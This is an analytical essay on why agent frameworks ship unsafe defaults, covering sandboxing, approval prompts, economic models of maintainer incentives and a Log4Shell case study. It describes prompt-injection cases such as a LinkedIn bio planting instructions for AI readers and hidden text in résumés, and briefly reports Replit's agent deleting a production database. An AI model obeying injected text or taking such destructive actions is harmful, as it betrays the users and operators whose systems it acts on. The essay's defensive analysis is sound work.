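# Why small open-source agent frameworks ship powerful but unsafe defaults

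## Agent frameworks, default settings and the people who maintain them

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, such as a command shell, a file system, a web browser or a messaging account, and runs the model in a loop. The model itself only produces text, and the framework turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, opening a file or sending a message. Many frameworks are open source, so anyone can read, change and reuse the code for free. In *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026) followed fifteen of the leading projects. The oldest, a general-purpose library called LangChain, dates only from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

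Every framework has default settings, which apply when the user changes nothing. Many free frameworks have their riskiest abilities turned on by default, or their protections turned off. Some of these projects have one or two people behind them and others have large companies, so the reason for the unsafe defaults is less obvious than it looks.

### One request from start to finish

Someone who runs a framework on a home computer might message it from a phone, asking it to find last month's invoices in their email and list them in a spreadsheet. A long-running process on the computer receives the message, checks whether the sender is allowed, and sends the model the conversation so far and a list of the tools the model may use. The model returns a short piece of structured text naming a tool and its inputs, for instance the shell and a command to search a folder. The framework runs the command,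 adds its output to the conversation, and calls the model again. After a few rounds, or a few dozen, the model returns ordinary prose instead of a tool request, and the framework forwards it to the phone.

Two settings determine who can connect to the agent process and use it. The first is the network address it listens on. If this is the loopback address, only programs on the same computer can reach the process. If it is an address open to the whole network, other machines can too, and on a rented server that often means the entire internet. The second setting is whether the process requires a password or token from each caller or treats every caller as the owner.

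Two more settings control what happens after the model outputs a command. The first determines whether the framework runs the command immediately or waits for a person to approve it. The second determines whether the command runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change or reach, or directly on the computer. A command run directly has the same permissions as the user who started the framework, which for most people include access to their documents, saved passwords and the keys to other machines.

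A project can be strict about one of these and lax about another. OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant, listens only on loopback and refuses a wider address without a working login. But sandboxing is off by default and commands run on the host machine without prompts, according to *The trust boundary*, a page of its documentation.

Sandboxing can partly replace approval prompts, and vice versa. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, warns in its documentation of approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop reading what they approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) notes that a single refactoring job can trigger dozens of prompts, and cites Anthropic's figure that automatically allowing sandboxed commands cut the number of prompts by 84%. Without a sandbox, a framework's maintainers have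 to choose between prompting users often and letting the model act without approval.

The same survey covers 21 widely used agent systems, including commercial ones. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can access and fifteen can ask for approval at run time, but these features may be off by default. Defaults vary considerably across the systems. OpenAI's Codex starts with network access disabled, Claude Code asks before risky steps, and Aider, an open-source coding assistant, has no sandbox. Wang and colleagues attribute every public incident in their material to open defaults, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Two of their three examples of an open default are modes that users have to turn on, and they trace the one incident they name, in which Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025, to a sandbox that was configured too broadly.

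### Unsafe defaults, bugs and mistakes

A feature is opt-in if the user has to switch it on, and opt-out if it is on until the user switches it off. The difference is one line in a settings file, but many people never open that file. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-spreading attacks on agents, examined 104 publicly posted OpenClaw configurations and found the sandbox enabled in none of them. Nearly half were templates for others to copy and only 14 were active deployments, so the count is a poor estimate of how most people run OpenClaw. It does show how defaults spread, because people who copy a template also copy its settings.

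An unsafe default leaves a dangerous ability on, or a protection off, for users who have not chosen it. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, added an entry for something close to this long before agents. The entry, *CWE-1188*, covers products whose makers expect an administrator to change an insecure initial value. According to the entry, developers like a product to be as open and easy to use as possible out of the box, and assume that somebody will secure it later.

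Three versions of one accident illustrate the boundaries. In each, a stranger connects to a framework over the network and uses it to run commands.

- The login check is on, but a flaw in the code lets an empty password through. That is a bug. The program does something its authors never intended, and they will want to fix it.
- The login check works perfectly and ships switched off. That is an unsafe default. The code does exactly what its authors wrote it to do.
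- The login check ships switched on, and the owner turns it off because the phone would not connect. That is a mistake by the user, though a confusing program can invite it.

The distinction affects what officially counts as a vulnerability. The CVE Program is the international effort that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, the CVE number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Software companies, some open-source projects and other organisations authorised to assign these numbers follow the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026. Under these rules, an assigner should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially when they allow direct exploitation or cause surprising behaviour that the documentation barely covers. A well-documented change that an authorised user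 makes from the default should not be treated as a vulnerability.

A CVE assigner may make an exception and decide that a default is not a vulnerability if it is "consistently well-documented and widely-known". The rules describe such decisions as a matter of judgment and prone to dispute, and say that assigners should agree when a supplier calls its own default a vulnerability. A maintainer who receives a complaint about a default can therefore change the setting, which protects users who never read the manual, or describe it clearly in the manual. The second option is less work, doesn't break anyone's installation, and may be enough to avoid a CVE number.

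### Why text can be enough to run a command

Ordinary software has shells and open ports too, but someone may be able to attack an agent framework just by giving its model text to read, without finding a flaw in the code or getting past the login.

*LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio to force recruitment spam*, published by Tom's Hardware in May 2026, describes a software developer who was tired of automated messages from recruiters. The developer added a note to their LinkedIn biography, written to look like an administrator's command, that told any AI reading it to address the developer as "My Lord" and write in the English of the year 900. A recruiter's message then arrived in something like Old English, beginning "My Lord Arthur". The note was a prompt injection, which is text in a web page, message or file that a model treats as instructions even though its user did not write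 it.

Nobody has found a complete defense against prompt injection. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, a much older attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. Programmers can stop it by sending the form's contents to the database separately from the commands, so that the database treats them only as data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the user's request and a stranger's web page as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Filters and special training make an attack less likely to work, but David C thinks the problem may never be fully solved, and advises designers to assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools can do.

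If an agent's only tool writes recruitment messages, the worst outcome is embarrassment, but with a shell it is the loss of everything on the machine. In ordinary software, a shell runs commands only when a person types them or an attacker breaks in. An agent's shell takes commands from a model that may have just read incoming email, so a malicious message could influence what it runs. An agent that is always on may do this overnight, when nobody is watching. Approval prompts, where they exist, then either block the task until someone responds or are approved as a formality. A sandbox matters most in this situation because it limits the damage without anyone having to be awake.

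Running the whole task in a single sandbox is not a full answer either. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a sandboxing tool for Linux, borrows the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out. A legitimate task often needs all three. If the user in the invoice example also wants the spreadsheet sent to an accountant, a sandbox that allows this would also let a thief send the data out. The paper's remedy is to split the task, so that the part that reads untrusted content has no network access and the part with network access never sees that content. This requires a redesign, which is considerably more work than changing a default.

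Hidden instructions also appear in ordinary documents. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports on research from Duke University and partners that found them in at least 1% of 200,000 sampled résumés. Those applicants were trying to get interviews rather than steal passwords, but a person who asks an agent to sort a few hundred applications can still expect it to encounter hidden instructions.

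### Who decides what ships

A maintainer is a person who decides what goes into an open-source project and publishes its releases. Many frameworks began with one maintainer, who put the code online under a permissive licence, which lets anyone use and resell the software and typically disclaims all warranty. The developer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It now has maintainers at its own foundation and others with jobs elsewhere, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

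The public measures of success are download counts and stars, which are bookmarks that any user of GitHub, the site that hosts most of these projects, can give with one click. Both rise when a program does something impressive in the first ten minutes, and neither reflects whether it has leaked anyone's files. AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, gained 111,967 stars in one month of 2023 thanks to demonstrations that circulated on social media, but Zhang and colleagues count only 9.4 code contributors per thousand stars, against 41.2 for LangChain. They also flag more than a quarter of the stars of Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, as anomalous, but don't claim that anyone bought them.

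Contributor counts are also a misleading measure of how many people maintain a project. The median project in that study had 618 code contributors, but more than half of the early ones never came back after their first weeks. Someone who once fixed a typo does not read security reports. Not all of these projects are small, since the sample includes frameworks published by Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Of the early contributors to Microsoft's Agent Framework, 58% showed signs of working for Microsoft, while about 1% of LangChain's early contributors had a visible tie to the company behind it.

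People who find a weakness usually report it to the maintainers privately. If the maintainers accept the report, they prepare a fix and publish a security advisory, which lists the affected versions, the severity and the type of flaw, often with a CVE number. Whether they accept it depends on the project's trust model, its statement of whom and what it assumes to be trustworthy. If a program is built for "one trusted operator", in OpenClaw's phrase, its maintainers need not treat that operator's power to run any command as a flaw. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide from two open-source foundations, urges maintainers to write down which configurations they do not support. AI tools now produce many duplicate and far-fetched reports, and tired volunteers can cite a written policy when declining them, though they can also cite it to decline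 a sound report about a bad default.

Security advisories are an incomplete record of unsafe defaults, because a default that maintainers regard as intended behaviour may never produce one. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 and found mostly familiar coding errors, such as passing unchecked input to a shell. They read 100 of these more closely and judged that 20 involved a model with more autonomy or permission than it should have had, and 18 involved prompt injection. Advisories have no standard field for recording either problem.

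### Four possible reasons

These defaults are usually explained by maintainers' lack of time and money. A sandbox has to work on several operating systems, it breaks things, and somebody has to answer the complaints. If lack of resources is the main reason, projects with paid staff should ship safer defaults, and funding should lead other projects to change theirs. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the strictest defaults belong to products of large companies such as OpenAI and Google. But those companies also have paying customers and a reputation to lose, so the comparison doesn't show whether resources or incentives explain their stricter defaults. If a project has already built a protection but leaves it switched off, that would count against the explanation.

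Perhaps users reward permissive defaults. Newcomers notice at once when an agent cannot reach a file, but rarely notice when a restriction blocks an attack. According to GitHub, users complained when OpenClaw tightened its restrictions. AutoGPT may be a counterexample. It kept fewer than 35% of its early contributors, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its lack of safeguards such as human checkpoints and limits on endless loops. They did not test that explanation, though, and an agent that wastes its owner's money in a loop directly annoys the owner, unlike a missing sandbox.

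Another possible explanation is that unsafe defaults mostly harm people other than the maintainer. Economists call this an externality, an effect of a decision on people who didn't make it. The maintainer of a free program gets repository stars even when users or their employers have passwords stolen. If so, we would expect defaults to change when the harm also affects the maintainer, through bad publicity, a flood of reports or a legal duty, whether or not the maintainer receives any money.

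The remaining possibility is that maintainers think the defaults are right. In their view, an assistant that cannot act on the computer is of little use, and the person who installs it owns the machine. Maintainers who believe this will defend the setting in public, write it into the trust model, and keep it even when the safer alternative would take one line of code. A lack of money and a belief in the default can both be present in the same project, so the cases that follow include organisations that could easily have paid for a different default.

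## Who gains and who pays when a risky feature is on by default

The economic explanation of insecure software predates agent frameworks by about two decades. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) begins with fraud at cash machines. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while US banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. Anderson's general rule is to expect problems when the party who could protect a system is not the one who suffers if it fails.

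The maintainer of an agent framework could protect the system, but the user suffers if it is left unprotected, so the user's loss is an externality of the maintainer's decision. A maintainer who gives away useful software also creates a large positive externality. Users' decisions can harm others too. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 for anti-virus software to protect their own computers, but not even $1 to stop those computers being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Someone who connects an agent to a work email account similarly puts their employer and everyone they correspond with at some risk.

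Anderson also explains why companies ship products before securing them. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, copies cost almost nothing, and switching to a rival is expensive, so one product tends to take most of the market. He calls the policy "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in such markets. A platform also needs outside developers, and mandatory security makes their work harder. Anderson attributes the weak protections in Windows 95 and 98 to this. Agent frameworks compete for plugin authors in much the same way, even when the framework is free.

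Maintainers of free software benefit from a large audience. Lerner and Tirole (2000), in *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, studied three early projects and identified two delayed rewards, career prospects (including access to venture capital) and recognition from other programmers. Both are stronger when more of the right people can see the work. They expected weak rewards for work that helps unsophisticated users, such as documentation, simple interfaces and technical support. A safe default fits that description because it mostly helps people who would not know to ask for it. Other programmers can admire the difficult engineering in a sandbox, but not the work of turning it on for everyone and answering the complaints. Maintainers could therefore have good reason to build a protection and leave it off.

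### Free riding on shared code

A sandbox that one person adds to an open-source framework is available to every user. People tend to supply too little of such shared goods because each of them can free ride, which means benefiting from other people's effort without contributing. Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), put this into a model. Participant *i* chooses an amount of effort *xᵢ*, which costs *cᵢ* per unit, and receives value *vᵢ* if the system works. The probability *P* that it works depends on *F*, which combines everyone's efforts. The participant's expected payoff is

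*P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ*

Varian considers three versions of *F*, using the walls of a city as an illustration.

- **Total effort:** *F* is the sum of all efforts, as when the strength of one wall depends on all the builders' work.
- **Weakest link:** *F* is the smallest effort, as when attackers climb the wall at its lowest point.
- **Best shot:** *F* is the largest effort, as when there are several walls and only the highest matters.

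Under total effort and best shot, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. Under weakest link, the participant with the lowest ratio determines how reliable the system is.

Security in a shared framework depends on people's effort in three ways. Reviewing code for flaws is close to a total-effort problem, where the result depends on everyone's combined work. An agent with ten plugins is a weakest-link system, because one malicious plugin may be enough to compromise it. Writing a safe default is a best-shot problem, since one good implementation serves everyone and poor ones add nothing.

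The shortfall in security work grows with the number of users. Suppose, for illustration, that a framework is certain to fail without security work, that every ten hours of work halves the chance of failure, that an hour costs $50, and that each user values a working system at $1,000. A user deciding alone would stop after about five hours. For 100 users together, the best total is about 71 hours. But if each user considers only their own benefit, the total stays at about five, because once someone has done five hours, a sixth is worth less to any single user than the $50 it costs.

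The work may also fall to someone who is less efficient at it. A maintainer who knows the code can probably write a sandbox with the least effort, but a bank that runs the framework has far more to lose, so it may have the higher ratio of benefit to cost. In Varian's model, the bank then does the work, with more effort than necessary. In practice, it might build the sandbox privately, which would protect nobody else.

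Varian also examines what happens when one participant moves first and the second can see that choice, as users can when a maintainer publishes a release. If the first has less to gain relative to cost than the second, the first contributes nothing and the second supplies the protection. This works only if the second can tell that protection is missing.

### Users who cannot see security

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when buyers cannot judge quality. In his example, used cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. A car of quality *q* is worth *q* to its owner and 1.5*q* to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A car of that quality is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price. Lowering the price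 also lowers the average quality, because the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, so no price produces any sales.

Anderson used the same argument to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes his later work with Tyler Moore, which argues that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers earn nothing extra for strengthening their code. Free frameworks still compete for users. If two frameworks perform equally well in a demonstration but the one with a sandbox takes longer to set up, newcomers have a visible reason to choose the other.

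The analogy to Akerlof's used-car market is imperfect, because his sellers know which cars are bad, whereas a maintainer may not know how often a default leads to a loss. A default is also easier to inspect than an engine, since anyone can read the documentation. But users cannot see how likely the default is to cause harm, and even specialists seldom measure how well agents stay within bounds. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of 100 papers on agents built for security work, found that 51% of the papers measured success or task completion and only 5% measured whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope.

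Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that help buyers in markets where quality is hard to judge. Free software usually comes without a guarantee, and certification has an incentive problem. Anderson describes how vendors pay for the evaluation of their own products under the Common Criteria scheme, which gives them a reason to look for the most lenient evaluator.

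### How much a default matters

The best evidence that people keep defaults comes from retirement saving. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared employees who had to sign up for a 401(k), an American workplace savings plan, with those hired after enrolment became automatic, who had to opt out. Participation was significantly higher under automatic enrolment. A substantial fraction of the new participants also kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice.

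*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) tested a third arrangement, in which new employees had to choose whether to enrol. This raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points over the usual opt-in procedure. Three months after hiring, employees' savings rates were about what they would have been after thirty months under opt-in. Many employees who had not signed up under opt-in evidently wanted to save but had put it off.

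Long-run effects can be much smaller. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) examined nine plans in *Smaller than We Thought?* and found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, largely because people changed jobs and withdrew the money. Some plans also raised contributions automatically over time, but only 40% of employees with that default accepted the first increase.

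Software users probably also stick with defaults out of inertia and read them as advice. A newcomer who finds a sandbox switched off may reasonably conclude that the developers consider it unnecessary. But a saver who stays out of a savings plan for a year can catch up later, while an unprotected agent can expose every password on a computer in a single night. Users probably also keep unsafe defaults more often than safe ones, because they are more likely to turn off a sandbox that blocks a task than to turn on one they have never missed.

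### A model of the maintainer's decision

Suppose a framework has *n* users, and each year a fraction *p* of them lose *H* dollars each because a risky feature is on. The maintainer bears a share *s* of the total loss, through damaged reputation and time spent on complaints. Switching to a safe default takes work worth *W*, loses the maintainer users worth *L*, and causes each user inconvenience worth *f*.

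The maintainer keeps the feature on when

*W + L > s × n × p × H*

Everyone together is better off with it off when

*n × p × H > W + n × f*

The second condition omits *L* on the assumption that users who leave go to a rival project, whose maintainer gains what the original maintainer loses.

In a hypothetical year, a framework has 10,000 users, and a risky feature that is on by default causes ten of them to lose $5,000 each, or $50,000 in total. The maintainer bears 1% of that, or $500. Switching to a safe default would take $2,000 of the maintainer's work and cost each user $2 in inconvenience, or $20,000 in total. Even if no users left, the maintainer would spend $2,000 to avoid losing $500, so the feature stays on. Turning it off would cost the maintainer and users $22,000 altogether and prevent $50,000 of harm, a net gain of $28,000.

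Each row below changes one number and keeps the rest, with *L* at zero.

| Quantity | Starting value | The maintainer turns the feature off if it is | Everyone together is better off with the feature on if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | above 40,000 | below about 670 |
| Share of users who suffer a loss | 0.1% | above 0.4% | below 0.044% |
| Loss per affected user | $5,000 | above $20,000 | below $2,200 |
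| Maintainer's share of the loss | 1% | above 4% | (no effect) |
| Work | $2,000 | below $500 | above $30,000 |
| Inconvenience per user | $2 | (no direct effect) | above $4.80 |

A permissive default can be right for a weekend project with 500 users and wrong for the same project a year later. In the table, growth alone would eventually give the maintainer enough reason to change it, but only if no users leave. If a safe default drove away 5% of users and each was worth $1 to the maintainer, *L* would be five cents per existing user. The maintainer's share of expected harm is also five cents per user, so the two would cancel out at any size, and the cost of the work would always make leaving the feature on the better choice for the maintainer.

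In this model, the safe default prevents all the harm. No sandbox does that, but in this example preventing 44% of the harm would be enough to make it worthwhile. The comparison also covers only one year, and if the work were a one-time job with no upkeep, the $500 saved each year would repay the maintainer after four years. So a maintainer who keeps the feature on must expect continuing work, stand to lose users by changing the default, or not be thinking four years ahead.

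A line in the manual is a poor substitute for a safe default. In the example, each user expects to lose $5 a year and would give up $2 in convenience to prevent it, a gain of $3. But if finding and understanding the setting takes fifteen minutes, and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, the effort costs $5, which is more than the first year's gain. Ten thousand users would spend 2,500 hours on a change that the maintainer could make once.

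### When a permissive default is right

Security specialists often ignore the user's time when they recommend precautions. Cormac Herley argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are usually being rational. By his test, a precaution is worthwhile only if the effort it takes is less than the reduction in the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. He estimated that phishing, the theft of passwords through fake websites, affected 0.37% of users a year and took each victim ten hours to sort out, an average of 2.22 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times the time lost to phishing.

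Approval prompts can easily fail this test. One minute a day spent on prompts comes to about six hours a year. At $20 an hour, that is $120 of time spent to avoid an expected loss of $5 in the example above. A sandbox that works without interrupting anyone passes easily. But Herley was writing about crimes for which banks usually refunded the money, and a user whose agent leaks private correspondence cannot undo the leak.

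Skilled users strengthen the case for a permissive default. If they run agents on disposable machines that hold nothing valuable, *p* might fall to 0.02%, and if they constantly need access that a sandbox blocks, *f* might rise to $10. With 10,000 such users, the safe default would prevent $10,000 of harm but cost $102,000, so keeping the feature on would clearly be right.

Users' skill is a weaker argument for an unsafe default than the inconvenience of a safe one, because an expert can turn off an unwanted sandbox in a minute, while a beginner may not know there is one to turn on. A project with both kinds of user could make everyone choose during installation. In a model of retirement saving, Carroll and colleagues found that a compulsory choice is better than any default when people tend to procrastinate and their preferences vary widely. They also found that financial illiteracy favours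 automatic enrolment over a compulsory choice. By analogy, asking about sandboxing works well for people who understand the question, and a safe default is better for those who don't.

### Funding, liability and cheaper sandboxes

Funding can lower *W*. In the example, a $2,000 grant for the safe default would cover the maintainer's work, and the maintainer would make the change unless the loss of users was worth more than $500. A grant with no conditions would not affect the comparison, because the change would still cost the maintainer more than it saved. *Security Incentivization* (2026) offers some evidence that targeted rewards work. In an experiment with software engineering students at the University of Klagenfurt, bonuses such as grade points for security improvements increased the security of their code. The experiment scored security with automated tools that count issues in code,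 which could easily miss a working sandbox that is off by default.

Companies that use a framework could also do the work themselves. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that they have a direct incentive to analyse the open-source software they depend on and contribute finished fixes instead of sending maintainers raw reports. This lowers *W*, though someone still has to review and support each fix.

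Liability raises *s*, and once the maintainer bears more than 4% of the harm, the safe default becomes the cheaper option. Varian shows that under total effort, whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply should be fined the costs that a failure imposes on everyone else. But a maintainer who is liable for all the harm has little reason to care about inconvenience to users. If *f* were $10, a safe default would cost users $100,000 to prevent $50,000 of harm, and a fully liable maintainer would still choose it unless enough users left. A volunteer could also stop publishing, which the model does not include. A negligence rule, under which the maintainer pays only for falling short of a set standard of care, would limit that risk. Varian finds that such a rule also works for weakest-link systems, where strict liability generally does not.

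Cheaper sandboxes lower *W* and *f*, and probably *L* as well, since a less intrusive sandbox drives away fewer users. If the work fell to $400 and the inconvenience to 50 cents per user, the maintainer would turn the feature off if the lost users were worth less than $100. The net gain to everyone would rise from $28,000 to $44,600.

Cheaper attacks could affect the maintainer similarly by raising *p*. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) recounts Adam Chlipala's argument that most software was safe only because the few experts able to attack it had more profitable targets. Automated bug-finding removes that protection, but it also lets maintainers check their own code before release. In the example, the risk to users would have to quadruple before the maintainer's share of the harm matched the cost of the work.

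If a project has already written a sandbox, most of the work in *W* is done. In the model, the only remaining reasons not to turn the sandbox on by default are the work of supporting it and the loss of users.

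## Log4Shell: a dangerous logging feature kept for compatibility

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events such as logins and errors. Its maintainers added a setting to turn off one of its features years before anyone told them the feature was dangerous, but they left the feature on by default. They later said they did this for backward compatibility, the principle that programs written for an old version should keep working with a new one. This is a common reason to leave a default alone, because users who rely on a feature they never configured will complain if a routine update turns it off.

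Volunteers maintain Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. *Lessons from Log4j* (Corbet, 2021) reports that nearly 7,000 other projects depended on Log4j by December 2021, and that it had no paid maintainers.

### How a log entry could load outside code

When someone fails to log in to a website, the site's software might give Log4j a message containing the user name they typed. Log4j adds other details, such as the time, following a pattern in a configuration file that the site's owner controls. The pattern can contain lookups, which are placeholders that Log4j replaces with values from elsewhere, such as the date or the name of the account running the program.

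Log4j 2, a complete rewrite that had its first stable release in 2014, did these steps in the wrong order. It inserted the message into the pattern, then searched the whole result for lookups, as Karwasz explains in *What if Log4Shell were to happen today?*, a talk he gave as the project's chair. If a stranger typed a placeholder into the user-name box, Log4j treated it like one the owner had written.

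One kind of lookup used the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), a standard part of Java that fetches data or program components by name, sometimes from another computer. An attacker had to run a server that the target could reach and get the target to log a placeholder naming that server. The attacker could put the placeholder in a user name or in the text a web browser sends to identify itself. Log4j then contacted the attacker's server. If the server sent back a packaged Java object, the target machine unpacked it and ran the code inside. Corbet points out that machines with no direct connection to the internet were vulnerable too, because public-facing programs can pass text to internal ones that log it.

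This was remote code execution, an attacker's ability to run programs on someone else's machine over a network. The flaw became known as Log4Shell, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it the maximum severity score of 10. It lies somewhere between a bug and an unsafe default, because the maintainers meant Log4j to fill in placeholders in messages and to support JNDI, but nobody intended the combination to give strangers control of a machine.

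### A feature accepted within a day

The JNDI lookup began with one user's request. On 17 July 2013, Ko told the Log4j mailing list that he wanted a separate log file for each web application on a server (Ko, 2013, *Lookup support for JNDI resources?*). Ralph Goers, a maintainer, replied the same day that the feature should be easy to write and that it would be great if Ko could supply the code. Ko's formal request, *JNDI Lookup plugin support* (LOG4J2-313), was for use in configuration files and cited a similar feature in Logback, a rival library. Any lookup that worked in the configuration also worked in logged messages, though Ko hadn't asked for that.

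The team added Ko's code on 18 July, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts. In *The long history of log4j*, Grobmeier (2025) recalls from his time as a maintainer that the team accepted it "without hesitation". JNDI was a core part of Java, and Log4j 2 was still a test version, so few people questioned or even noticed the change.

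The Board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood JNDI's security implications could have found the problem, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for one. Apache's developers told the Board that automated security tests would have missed it. Outside researchers later published warnings about JNDI in general, and in 2016 two of them demonstrated at Black Hat, a large security conference, how attackers could use JNDI lookups to run code. Grobmeier had not heard of Black Hat until Log4Shell became public.

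### The off switch

In November 2014 a user, löser, complained about lookups for a different reason. Apache Camel, a library for connecting systems, wrote its placeholders in the same notation as Log4j. When Camel logged one, Log4j tried to interpret it and produced an error. The report, *Ability to disable (date) lookup completely* (LOG4J2-905), objected that nobody could tell which text Log4j would interpret, and that a working program might break just by switching to Log4j 2. It asked for a way to disable all lookups and added that "it should probably off by default", apparently meaning the lookups.

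Goers preferred an option that users would add to their own message pattern, which would leave lookups on for everyone else. In *Ability to disable (date) lookup completely*, Goers described the code as very easy because it only had to check one true-or-false value. Karwasz says the team classed the existing behaviour as a feature. Version 2.7 added the option, and version 2.10 added a setting that covered a whole program. Both later proved incomplete, because Log4j still performed lookups in some messages that reached it by other routes.

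Both löser's report and Goers's reply are about garbled log entries, and neither mentions security. An opt-out was a reasonable answer to garbled entries, since anyone affected could see the problem and look for the setting, but it did not help people whose logs looked normal.

### Fifteen days from report to release

Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba, reported the vulnerability privately on 24 November 2021. Karwasz's timeline shows that the team discussed it the same day and requested a CVE number on 26 November, after Thanksgiving. Log4j's developers work in public, so their first patches became visible on 29 and 30 November. They merged the fix on 5 December and began the usual 72-hour release vote on 7 December.

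On 9 December users noticed that the public patch fixed a security hole, and a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured example of an attack. Chen also told the team that the fix didn't work, according to Grobmeier. The maintainers corrected it, held a second, seven-hour vote, and released version 2.15.0 that day, 15 days after the report, though the Board dates its public availability to 10 December. By then the patch had been public for nine days, giving attackers time to work out what it was for, although the Board found no confirmed malicious use before 9 December.

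Version 2.15.0 turned off lookups in messages by default. It also limited the servers and program components that JNDI could reach, as Goers had proposed in *Limit the protocols JNDI can use and restrict LDAP*. Both features remained in the library. Researchers soon found further flaws, and the team published four releases in less than three weeks.

| Release | Flaw it fixed | Flaw made public |
|---|---|---|
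| 2.15.0 | The original remote code execution flaw | 9 December |
| 2.16.0 | A second remote code execution flaw that 2.15.0 had left open | 14 December |
| 2.17.0 | A flaw that let attackers make a program unavailable | 18 December |
| 2.17.1 | Remote code execution by someone able to edit the logging configuration | 28 December |

The second release went much further than the first. It turned JNDI off by default, a change Goers (2021) wrote on 11 December in *Disable JNDI by default*. It also stopped Log4j from interpreting messages at all, as Goers had proposed in *Remove support for Lookups in messages*. Users could still turn JNDI on for their configuration files, the use Ko had wanted in 2013.

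### Was compatibility a good reason?

On 11 December Volkan Yazıcı, a member of the team, complained on Twitter that people were attacking unpaid volunteers over "a feature we all dislike yet needed to keep" for backward compatibility. If he was right about his colleagues, the maintainers kept a default they didn't believe in.

There is little sign that many users needed message lookups. Five days after Chen's private report, the team began reviewing a public proposal by Kozak to turn them off. Kozak wrote in *Message lookups should be disabled by default* that searches of GitHub and of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had turned up no use of the feature. Those searches could not cover companies' private code, and the Board notes that the Log4j team does not know who uses its software. The searches are still better evidence than a general worry that someone might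 depend on the feature.

SLF4J's *Comments on the log4shell(CVE-2021-44228) vulnerability*, which comes from the makers of Logback, explains that neither Log4j 2's predecessor, Log4j 1, nor its main rival, Logback, performed lookups in messages. Users switching from either could not have relied on lookups. For them, the default itself caused a compatibility problem, which löser had complained about only a few months after the first stable release, when turning lookups off would have disrupted far fewer programs than in 2021.

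If the maintainers had turned lookups off by default, and each of the nearly 7,000 open-source projects that depended on Log4j in 2021 had spent four hours checking for problems, the checks would have taken about 28,000 hours. The Board reports that a single US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4Shell. This rough comparison leaves out private software, and nobody could have made it in 2014 without knowing about the danger. But it shows how much of the work created by the default fell on people who had no part in choosing it.

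Most of the documented burden was this kind of defensive work. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, saw 400 attempted attacks per second five days after disclosure. Yet by July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, and it found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. It also warned that nobody had reliable figures, since many organisations did not record such attacks and reporting was mostly voluntary.

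Karwasz offers two more general reasons why risky features stay in a library. The first is that features bring users. Ko's request partly supports this, because Ko pointed to something similar in Logback, and developers had several logging libraries to choose from. But the request got no votes from other users, and Kozak found nobody using lookups in messages. A long list of features may attract people even if hardly anyone uses most of them, but it would attract them just as well if the riskier ones were off by default.

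His other reason is that volunteers have a right to their features in exchange for their work. A project that pays nobody has few other rewards to offer, and a developer whose feature is deleted may leave. But this is an argument for keeping a feature in the project, not for enabling it by default, since the person who wrote it can switch it on. It also fits this case badly, because Ko was an outside contributor who wanted JNDI in configuration files, and Goers, who had answered Ko's request, himself proposed removing lookups from messages.

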